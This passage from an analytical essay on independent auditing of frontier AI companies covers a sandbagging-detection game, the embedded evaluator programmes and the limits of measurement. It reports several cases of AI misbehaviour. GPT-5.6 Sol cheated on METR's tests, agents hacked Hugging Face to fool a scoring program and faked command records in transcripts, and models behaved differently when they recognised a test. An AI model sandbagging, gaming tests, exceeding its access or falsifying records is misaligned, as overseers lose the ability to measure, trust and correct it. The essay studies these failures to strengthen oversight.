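Fine-tuning was poor at distinguishing sandbaggers from decoys but very good at undoing the sandbagging. One correct worked example was enough to restore both sandbaggers to full performance. However, the decoys sometimes improved too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. This may not matter much for a capability threshold. The auditor of the hacking model needs to know how well it can hack, and can use the higher score without knowing why the first one was low.

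Training the models on other kinds of test, or training them not to refuse, didn't work. The auditor needs a correct example of the specific task being tested, and there may be no such example for an attack that no human expert has yet carried out.

The game was harder than a real audit in some ways and easier in others. The red team trained the underperformance directly into the models, as a dishonest developer might, and a flaw that arose by accident could be easier to find. The models also didn't reason about sandbagging in their chains of thought, where a real sandbagger might reveal what it was doing. On the other hand, a password lock may be easier to remove than a strategy the model worked out for itself, since a model with such a strategy could resist the retraining. The blue team also knew what kind of fault it was looking for, which auditors often won't. Taylor and colleagues give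 no error rates for their methods, because they had only ten models, counting those from an easier trial game, and a single blue team. The game is therefore good evidence that a determined developer could fool capable auditors who have the weights and limited time, but weak evidence about how often auditors would miss a flaw that nobody planted.

### Training data and code

The blue team never saw the red team's training data. Seeing examples with and without the password would probably have revealed the sandbagging models quickly. Training records are useful to an auditor mainly because they can replace a difficult question about what is going on inside a model with a much easier one about what the company did to it.

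The records also help answer questions that testing cannot. An auditor who can search a model's training data can find out whether the test questions were in it, which was the doubt about o3's mathematics score. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports a related point from John Steidley of Palisade Research, which studies whether models resist being switched off. He said that if a model does well on a test of whether it accepts shutdown, only this kind of access can establish whether the company trained it to do well on that test.

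Training logs matter for similar reasons. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and gets a numerical reward for each. If the model earned high rewards for attempts in which it hid mistakes, its training encouraged it to hide them, even if the company didn't intend this. An auditor can check for this only by seeing the attempts together with their rewards.

This is also the material companies least want to share. A person familiar with the companies' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that the same information can be both crucial intellectual property and relevant to a model's risks. Even an auditor who gets this material has to trust that the company has handed over all of it.

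### Documents, messages and staff

The last of the four claims is that staff followed the framework and reported everything that mattered. The evidence on this is in internal reports, meeting records, messages and people's memories.

Reviewers of risk reports already get some of the access an auditor needs. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, so the reviewers could see what the public version left out, but for many of the claims they had to assume that Anthropic was answering in good faith. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic shared a draft of its own internal review and answered more than two dozen questions about the report. METR also got benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers when it later studied the pace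 of Anthropic's research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

A company can prepare for written questions and formal interviews because it knows what the auditor has asked, but staff wrote most of its internal messages for each other. If an engineer complained in March that the hacking exercises were too easy, an auditor who reads the messages can find the complaint without knowing to ask about it. Auditors can also discover such problems through conversations with staff. "They help you find your blind spots," Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR.

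Some staff will presumably move delicate conversations elsewhere once they know that auditors are reading their messages. Employees who talk to auditors may be wrong or have a grudge, but an auditor who also has the transcripts and training logs can check much of what they say.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues proposed a series of AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each requiring deeper access than the one below. At AAL-1, the lowest, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. At AAL-2, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. At the upper levels, the auditor assumes even less and covers the full range of relevant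 systems, processes and risks. An AAL-4 audit would be thorough enough to rule out material deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues argue that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and they want companies, governments and philanthropists to fund research and early pilots. The sandbagging game shows some of the technical difficulty. The blue team had direct access to the models and still couldn't reliably tell which ones the red team had made to underperform.

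Completeness is another obstacle. An auditor who receives 10,000 test transcripts can check every one and still not know whether the company withheld another thousand. To find out, the auditor needs a record that the company can't easily edit. One possibility is a tamper-resistant log of what the company's chips were running, so that a large block of computing time with no matching transcripts would stand out. Brundage and colleagues include the allocation of computing power among the things auditors should see, but auditors given the company's own figures would still need a way to verify them.

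Secrecy also creates organisational problems. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive information on site to a few members of the audit team under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise it. The rest of the team would then have to rely on those few colleagues, or the whole team would have to rely on an AI system that auditors would also need to check.

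### Time

Even deep access is of little use to an auditor without enough time to use it. In April 2025, METR said it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini compared with the earlier o1, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that the models could score higher with more elicitation. OpenAI denied compromising on safety.

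The complaint was consistent with City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, which cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI was giving testers days, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI pointed to its automated tools and its testing of near-final models. Automation saves time on existing tests, but it helps less when an auditor sees something odd and has to invent a new test to understand it, as METR might have wanted to do with o3's tendency to manipulate tests in its own favour.

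A test that is rushed or stopped early tends to make a model look less capable than it is, and the company that sets the schedule often prefers that result.

The Hugging Face investigation had the same problem on a larger scale. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI at first gave the three researchers two days on site, then invited them back twice. If all three worked eight hours on each of the six days, they spent 144 person-hours there, less than the blue team spent on the first phase of the sandbagging game. The researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

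The timing of an auditor's access matters as well as its length. TecnoAndroid notes that until recently, companies brought in outsiders shortly before launch. By then the company may have been using the model internally for months, and no outsider has observed its training. METR said in its statement on o3 that capability tests before launch are not sufficient on their own to manage risk. Its *Frontier Risk Report* examines companies periodically, whether or not they are about to release anything. Brundage and colleagues add that audit results can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems, and they want findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

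### What the companies granted in 2026

The embedded programmes of late 2026 differ most in how far auditors can investigate beyond a fixed question. METR's six staff at Anthropic have company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Apollo Research's six staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. Their access covers agreed claims, specific models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Transluce published its own terms for its six-week programme.

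| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |
| Models and records | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's risk staff use them | Relevant code, data, training runs with rewards, and checkpoints | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
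| Staff | Anthropic's employees may share information as they would with a colleague on alignment risk | Employees OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others | Employees OpenAI has approved |
| Internal messages | Not among the stated exclusions | No access to Slack | No access to Slack |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | OpenAI decides on any request for more |
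| Place and time | On Anthropic's premises, ongoing | Inside OpenAI, four months | On OpenAI's premises, six weeks |

Anthropic's terms are the broadest of the three, but they don't give evaluators automatic access to details of a model's architecture, or basic design. According to Clubic, Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, and it separates the evaluation team from other METR staff for the same reason. The company says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. An auditor could probably investigate most incidents without them. They would matter more if Anthropic argued that its models were safe because staff could read their reasoning, since the architecture affects how much of its reasoning a model has to write down. METR is also the only organisation with this level of access. Anthropic has two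 lower tiers, and SecureBio's review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons falls into the lowest, which is for narrowly defined investigations.

Apollo's terms are narrower but give it deep access in places. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims Apollo will examine: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it during internal use, and anyone monitoring the models could detect the reasoning behind it. Each claim needs different evidence. The first needs training runs and their rewards, which Apollo will get. The third needs records of how OpenAI's staff have used the models and what happened, so Apollo will depend more on which periods OpenAI agrees to open. OpenAI has promised not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable, but Apollo can hardly check that promise when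 OpenAI cites security as its reason for withholding data.

METR will start its work at OpenAI with the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR can choose what to look for in it and will get checkpoints, records of the model's attempts and monitoring records. METR and OpenAI also plan a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. In a footnote quoted by Mother Jones, OpenAI conceded that the first assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. In that proposal, METR wrote that outside experts should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

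Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it isn't obviously an audit, because OpenAI has not named a claim for Goodfire to check.

### The dispute over "employee-like" access

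Critics say that OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access." Von Arx told NPR that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack until OpenAI fired him and two colleagues who worked on safety. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

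The most damaging part of this criticism concerns the rules on staff contact. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An auditor may most need to hear from employees who think the company has made a mistake, and under this rule they can expect their employer to find out. A separate clause restricts what Apollo can publish from staff conversations. According to Reuters, METR's own proposal had called for developers to allow private interviews.

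OpenAI replied by citing the lack of standards for embedded evaluations and said it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, the ones most important for checking key safety claims. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that access may include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs.

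Ahmad has a point about depth. For a well-defined claim, such as whether training rewarded subversion, a team with access to the right training runs may learn more in four months than an auditor who has unrestricted access but doesn't know where to look. OpenAI also provided this access without any law requiring it, and Mowshowitz, who considers Altman's pledge unmet, welcomes the programme and the choice of partners. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements, plausibly, as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, but did not mention Altman's pledge.

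But unlike employees, outsiders confined to agreed questions can't follow a problem from one team to another. To anticipate the Hugging Face attack, an auditor with a narrow brief for that model would have needed to guess that its agents might attack another company to cheat on a test. In its reply, OpenAI defends the access as useful but doesn't argue that it matches an employee's. Transluce will publicly report which of its requests for more access OpenAI approves or declines. The two plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, after the pilot, but haven't settled the details.

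## Whether auditors are able to judge frontier models

Deep access is useful only to auditors who can interpret what they find. Critics doubt that they can, because the science of measuring AI is immature, there are too few auditors, and nobody certifies them. People often treat these objections as one, but they call for different remedies. Hiring more auditors wouldn't fix tests that don't work, and certifying auditors wouldn't give an understaffed team more time.

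### Three measurements of one model

METR's best-known measure of ability is the time horizon. Its staff give a model a large set of tasks that people have also completed, and they rate each task by how long it took a person. They then estimate the length of task that the model completes half the time. If t is the time a person needs and h is the model's horizon, the curve they fit is roughly

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

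where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It had better access than many outside testers get: the final model, a version without guardrails, the raw chain of thought, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk. But METR detected more cheating than it had with any public model it had tested on the same agent software. In some tasks, the model hid code in its draft answers to reveal the tests used to grade them. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

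The result depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work.

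The estimates vary so much because a few long tasks determine the upper end of the curve. After METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks were eight hours or longer. In a hypothetical case, a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks and 45% of 16-hour tasks, and the curve through those two points gives a horizon of about 13 hours. If counting cheats as successes raises the 45% to 75%, the horizon rises to 256 hours.

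None of the three rules for scoring cheating is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure understates the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do, although breaking the test is relevant evidence when the threshold concerns hacking ability. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

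METR didn't consider any of the figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. This was a sensible approach, but it made METR's conclusion depend partly on OpenAI's own results.

METR was also reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported the model's cheating and concealment, since a company that notices small misbehaviour should also notice serious misbehaviour. That inference now looks weak. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI's agents had been hacking through several systems for two months before they reached Hugging Face in July, and nobody had realised what they were doing. METR published its report during that period,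 on June 26. It did warn in the report that pre-release tests could not establish whether models were learning to evade a company's monitoring.

### Why longer tasks are harder to test

On November 20, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update on public models' abilities that matter for AI research. The post's full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes more open-ended and much longer tasks than before, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring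 philosophical arguments.

Both additions make testing more expensive. A program can check whether code works, but an expert has to read a proposed evaluation to judge whether it's good, and experts may disagree. Long tasks also need people to complete them first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that getting two people to attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars, excluding the cost of designing the tasks. If horizons kept doubling every four months, they would grow from 16 hours to 64 within eight months, and METR would need longer tasks again.

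Outsiders have criticised METR for falling behind. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticises METR for lacking tasks that take between 16 hours and five days, a gap that the November update partly addresses. It also criticises METR for not testing models inside Claude Code or Codex, the agent tools that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. If much of a model's practical ability comes from such tools, METR will underestimate that ability.

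Measuring a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete also has problems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AI systems than tasks that take people two. Progress from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold gains. This could mislead an auditor who extends the trend to predict when a model will cross a threshold.

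Test results may also be a poor guide to performance in real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used companies' internal data to estimate the length of task that their agents complete 80% of the time, and got about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Projections based on METR's benchmark were 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the gap arises because METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. The projections also came from other people, who extended METR's results using a separate index. But if Naam is even roughly right, benchmarks can exaggerate what a model does in practice, while METR's rule on cheating and its choice of agent software can understate what the model could do. Because the errors can run in both directions, an auditor can't correct for them by adding a safety margin to one side.

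### Models that notice they are being tested

A model that recognises a test can behave better during it than it would in real use. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Repeating the test doesn't help, because a model that behaves well whenever it's being watched will pass every time. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, warned in a statement quoted by NPR that models now understand their situation so well that researchers are losing the ability to test how they behave when they think nobody is watching or controlling them.

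In August 2026, Transluce reported an experiment that kept the tasks the same and changed who the model thought was asking. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that the effects were small on average. But when the user appeared to work at an AI company, the model tended to answer more carefully and to reason longer and more critically. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, so even an auditor with the full chain of thought may find no sign of the problem. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said the field doesn't really know how to solve it.

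Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't think they are looking. Embedded auditors are well placed to do this because companies use new models internally before release. Steinhardt objected that sampling ordinary use doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors probably need to test models as well as sample their use, since records of real use can show what a model has done but not how it would respond to a new opportunity to misbehave.

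Some of the evidence is encouraging. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR there was fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks to pursue goals beyond the task. The July attack is consistent with this, because the agents were trying to get a passing score.

### Companies have the same trouble

These faults also affect self-assessment. The attack on Hugging Face began during OpenAI's own testing on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Some exercises were impossible by mistake, and agents given them looked for ways to cheat. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI describes its measurements of how AI is changing its research as "still partial". When METR studied the pace of research at Anthropic, the company's researchers shared METR's doubts about how to interpret the data, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

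The science of evaluating frontier models is immature, which is a reason to distrust confident verdicts from anyone. It doesn't favour leaving the verdict to the company, which uses similar tests and has a stake in the result. Companies do have some advantages, including more computing power, more time with the model and records of how staff use it. Giving auditors the same records would greatly reduce that advantage.

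A stronger objection is that a poor measurement may reassure people more when it comes from an independent auditor than when it comes from the company. METR avoided this with GPT-5.6 Sol, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. METR published all three estimates and endorsed none. A reader who saw only the 11.3-hour estimate would have thought the model was much better understood than it was.

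### A few dozen organisations

Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Even METR, one of the most prominent, warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may measure new models late or skip them because its capacity is limited. METR and Apollo Research each assigned six people to their first embedded teams at Anthropic and OpenAI.

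The companies work on a larger scale. OpenAI says that in October 2026 its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. At the higher rate, one researcher would use $1 million worth in about six weeks, which is the amount needed to time people on 50 long tasks.

Tight company schedules make the shortage of auditors worse. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research said outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's release. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test Astra's biological abilities, but SecureBio got four and cut the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. A bigger team could have done more in four days, but SecureBio's main problem was the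 timetable, which money for auditors wouldn't fix.

Specialists are harder to add than computing power. Chiodo argues that an audit team must match the development team role for role, because auditors can't check work that none of them understands. Governments would need many such specialists to do the audits themselves. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), compared audit systems in nine industries and estimated that a public body covering the US or the EU might need hundreds of employees, as in nuclear safety and life sciences. They call this a rough first approximation, and it predates embedded auditing, which needs people at each company for months.

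### The Hugging Face investigation

The Hugging Face attack was a hard test of outsiders' capacity. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on an unauthorised message board, and about 1,300 very long transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Reading the board alone, at ten seconds per message or file, would take about 194 hours, well over the roughly 144 hours that the three could have worked on site between them.

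This is why they relied on AI agents for much of the analysis, and the investigation used roughly $400,000 in API credits. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous", The Indian Express reported. The models doing the analysis were similar to those involved in the attack and often accepted the rogue agents' reasoning. This credulity and METR's later finding that models couldn't design a useful evaluation are serious problems for anyone who hopes AI will make up for the shortage of auditors.

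Some of the records were also false. Agents had found a way to make it look as if they had run a different command, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained such substitutions. All the substitutions they saw were small, but an auditor can no longer assume that a transcript is accurate just because the company hasn't altered it.

OpenAI invited the investigators back because their first report raised questions about how the company had assembled the data and their second pointed out gaps. It then supplied a fuller set of transcripts. At first the investigators thought "PHASEONE", a word that recurred in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually that of a key organiser that had sent hundreds of assignments to others. If they had left after two days, they might have published the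 mistake.

The investigators still produced a much better account than the public had before. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says OpenAI first reported that its agents broke in to steal solutions to a test. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it, and locking away the answers wouldn't remove that motive.

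The investigators disclosed several limits in the report. A small part of the agents' activity was missing from the data, and one AI classifier was so poor at distinguishing two kinds of tampering that the investigators merged them. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training or the later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators also admitted that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some decisions about wording and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions. Even a capable team of three could not read all the material from one week of one incident.

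### Producing evidence and checking it

An auditor may not need to repeat everything a company does. On the forum LessWrong, Buck of Redwood Research distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence. Testing whether a model can build a cyberattack generates a fact, while analysis means deciding whether that fact and many others support a company's claim that its model is safe. Analysis may take quite different skills. He expects outsiders to generate only a small share of the facts that matter, and he sees little reason for the people who test a company's security to work for the organisation that makes the overall assessment.

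This division would make the shortage more manageable. Specialists could run a few difficult tests at several companies, while a smaller group with broad experience examined each company's overall argument. The division also weakens the case for Chiodo's role-for-role rule, because someone checking whether staff followed a safety framework must understand the tests well enough to spot a bad one but needn't know how to train a model.

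The analysts still need a way to check the facts they are given. If the company supplies all of them, a missing test can lead even an excellent analyst to the wrong answer. A sensible compromise is for auditors themselves to choose, and then repeat, the few tests on which the company's conclusion most depends. This can fail too, as in the GPT-5.6 Sol case, where METR ran the decisive test but could not interpret the result and had to fall back on scores from OpenAI.

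### What has changed since 2024

In a 2024 online discussion, an Anthropic employee wrote that third-party audit felt like a "fabricated option", one that people discuss as though it were available when it isn't. The employee knew of no outside group that could do such an audit. A METR staff member called this kind of claim misleading. The staff member conceded that METR was short of capacity and could not promise thorough tests for every leading company at short notice, but said the companies' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than METR's capacity or expertise. The staff member also suggested that a METR employee could sit inside a company and observe its processes, which would be less laborious.

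Two years later, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to try this. Before its embedded team started at Anthropic, METR studied the company's pace of research from August 12 to October 29, with access to internal company data. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected to find that AI was speeding up the work substantially, but concluded that it probably was. These experts changed their minds after seeing Anthropic's data, which supports METR's 2024 argument that it lacked access more than skill.

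The Anthropic employee's description is therefore out of date. METR's answer is also less complete than it was, because access is no longer the only constraint on auditors. Better access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning helped METR see the cheating but didn't help it decide which score to believe. At OpenAI, the Hugging Face investigators asked for more transcripts, got them, and then had more than they could read. Access remains a problem where companies set narrow terms or short deadlines, but auditors who overcome those restrictions are now limited by their methods and staff.

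### Certifying the auditors

Auditors of frontier AI companies don't have to pass an examination, and Krywko reports that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves. Anthropic's first two partners for embedded evaluation were Accenture, a global consulting firm, and METR, a research nonprofit. Both may be suitable, but neither has a certification that outsiders could check.

Accreditation would fill that gap. An accrediting body could examine an auditor's staff, methods and security, then approve it for particular kinds of work. It could also test candidates on models with hidden faults, as in the sandbagging game. Choosing a pass mark would probably be hard, since a capable team in that game misclassified three of the five models. Accreditation could start with governance and security audits, which Stein and colleagues note are well established in other industries, and cover detecting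 deceptive models only once somebody can do it reliably.

Auditors can also organise through industry groups such as the AI Evaluator Forum, chaired by Conrad Stosz of Transluce. Its AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions and includes questions about testing conditions and conflicts of interest. The public learned from an AEF-1 disclosure how little time SecureBio had with Astra. A consortium could go further by sharing the cost of long tasks and lending specialists to members facing a deadline. However, auditors who all used the same tasks would tend to make the same mistakes, and a single leak could compromise the tests for all of them. An industry group that writes the rules for its own members also has a version of the conflict of interest that audits are meant to address.

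A separate body could inspect the auditors. After the Enron scandal, the US created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit company accounts. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies in nuclear cybersecurity audit the auditors as well as judging the evidence. For AI, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests that need access to a model's internals. Private firms could handle governance, security and black-box tests under public oversight. The study compares how industries arrange audits but doesn't measure which arrangement works best, so it is better evidence that such a system is feasible than that it would catch a dangerous model.

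An inspector could check a sample of an audit's work instead of redoing the whole audit. In a case like Hugging Face, it could pick 50 transcripts at random, have people read them closely, and count how often the AI analysts had been deceived. That would need far fewer people than the original investigation, but they would have to be at least as skilled, and at first they would come from the same few dozen organisations. The inspector would also have to revise its requirements often. If it had made METR's time horizon test compulsory in January 2026, by June it would have been enforcing a test that no longer gave METR reliable results.

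## Who chooses and pays the auditor

In most industries that use private auditors, the audited company chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. This arrangement, known as auditee-pays, moves the conflict of interest from the company to the auditor. An AI company no longer grades its own test of its model's hacking ability, but the auditor who does knows that a verdict of "above the threshold" would delay a launch and might lose the auditor a client.

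A company can seek a favorable report without asking for a false one by looking for an auditor with a record of mild ones, a practice called auditor shopping. Other auditors will see who gets the work, which gives them a reason to be mild too. Auditors may also be biased without realizing it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, whose experiment on auditors appears below, cite work by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

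### When honesty pays

Suppose that keeping a client is worth V to an auditor, and that an honest report would lose the client. If the auditor softens the report, there is a probability q that somebody checks the work, discovers this and imposes a penalty P. An auditor who cares only about money will then report honestly if

q × P > V

For example, if a renewal is worth $2 million, the penalty has to be above $10 million when the chance of a check is 20%, and above $40 million when the chance is 5%.

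The $10 million figure assumes that every check finds the problem. If checks catch only half of softened reports, the penalty has to be above $20 million. A small auditor with only $3 million would close before it paid $10 million, so a penalty would deter it only if the chance of being caught were above two in three. But companies sometimes rehire critical auditors. If an honest report loses the client only half the time, V falls to $1 million and the required penalty to $5 million.

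The condition omits conscience, which keeps many auditors honest without any penalty, and self-deception, which penalties can't easily deter because a biased auditor may sincerely believe the report. Both are reasons to reduce V as well as raise the penalty. If the company can neither choose nor dismiss the auditor, a lenient report earns the auditor nothing, so even a small penalty is enough to deter one.

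### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of these ideas comes from audits of factory pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state. Since 1996, the state had required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Under this rule, each plant in the study hired and paid a private firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution and reported to the plant and the regulator.

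The written rules were strict. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. A plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, often less than it cost to measure the pollution, so some auditors probably skipped some readings. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review. Losing certification was also a weak threat, because an auditor known for honesty might have lost the same clients anyway.

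The researchers took all 473 plants in two regions that were subject to these private audits and randomly placed half of them in a new system. It differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, set in advance, which covered the cost of measuring and left a modest profit.
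- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which plants the agency would visit.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the agency's.

To see how honestly auditors reported under the old system, the researchers also sent the agency to a random sample of the other plants. Auditors there had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29% of audits. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because that looked more believable than a very clean result.

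Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, which lowers that rate from 29% to about 6%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported more truthfully when the plant wasn't choosing and paying them.

Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a separate survey about six months after the last audit visit. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, which fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

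The researchers introduced the four changes together, so they couldn't isolate the effect of each, but they found non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. Higher pay alone might not have been enough. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

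### What carries over to AI

Certification and limits on repeat work didn't make auditors honest while plants could still choose and pay them. A certification scheme for AI auditors could have the same weakness. The experiment also shows that companies may behave better when they expect accurate reports, provided somebody can punish them.

The repeat readings would be much harder to copy for AI audits. In Gujarat, a technician could measure the same pollutant at the same place and compare the result with a legal limit. Checking an AI audit could cost nearly as much as doing it, especially after an incident as large as the Hugging Face attack. A second auditor might also disagree for good reasons, as METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show. Fining auditors for differing from a checker would encourage them all to use the same method, even a bad one.

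Some AI audits would still be fairly easy to check. If a company keeps an exact copy of the model, a second team can repeat the hacking tests months later, whereas nobody can remeasure the smoke a factory emitted last month. A second reader can also confirm whether executives approved a safeguard on the date the auditor reported.

In theoretical work that Duflo and colleagues discuss, the economist David Rahman proposes another approach, in which an overseer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. Duflo and colleagues thought repeat readings were a good substitute in Gujarat because pollution already varies. For AI, Rahman's version may be more practical. An overseer could put 20 transcripts of known misbehaviour among the thousands an auditor receives, then count how many appear in the findings. This test would be cheap and, unlike most questions about frontier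 models, would have a clear right answer. However, the company would have to help without warning the auditor, and the overseer would learn little about faults that nobody had thought to plant.

### Financial audits and credit ratings

The accounting profession continued to let companies pay their own auditors and put more effort into checking those auditors. Before its collapse in 2001, the energy company Enron was paying the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million a year for its audit and another $27 million for other work. If Andersen had valued the account at $52 million and faced a 20% chance of being checked, the penalty needed to keep it honest would have been $260 million. If it had valued only the audit fees, the penalty would have been $125 million.

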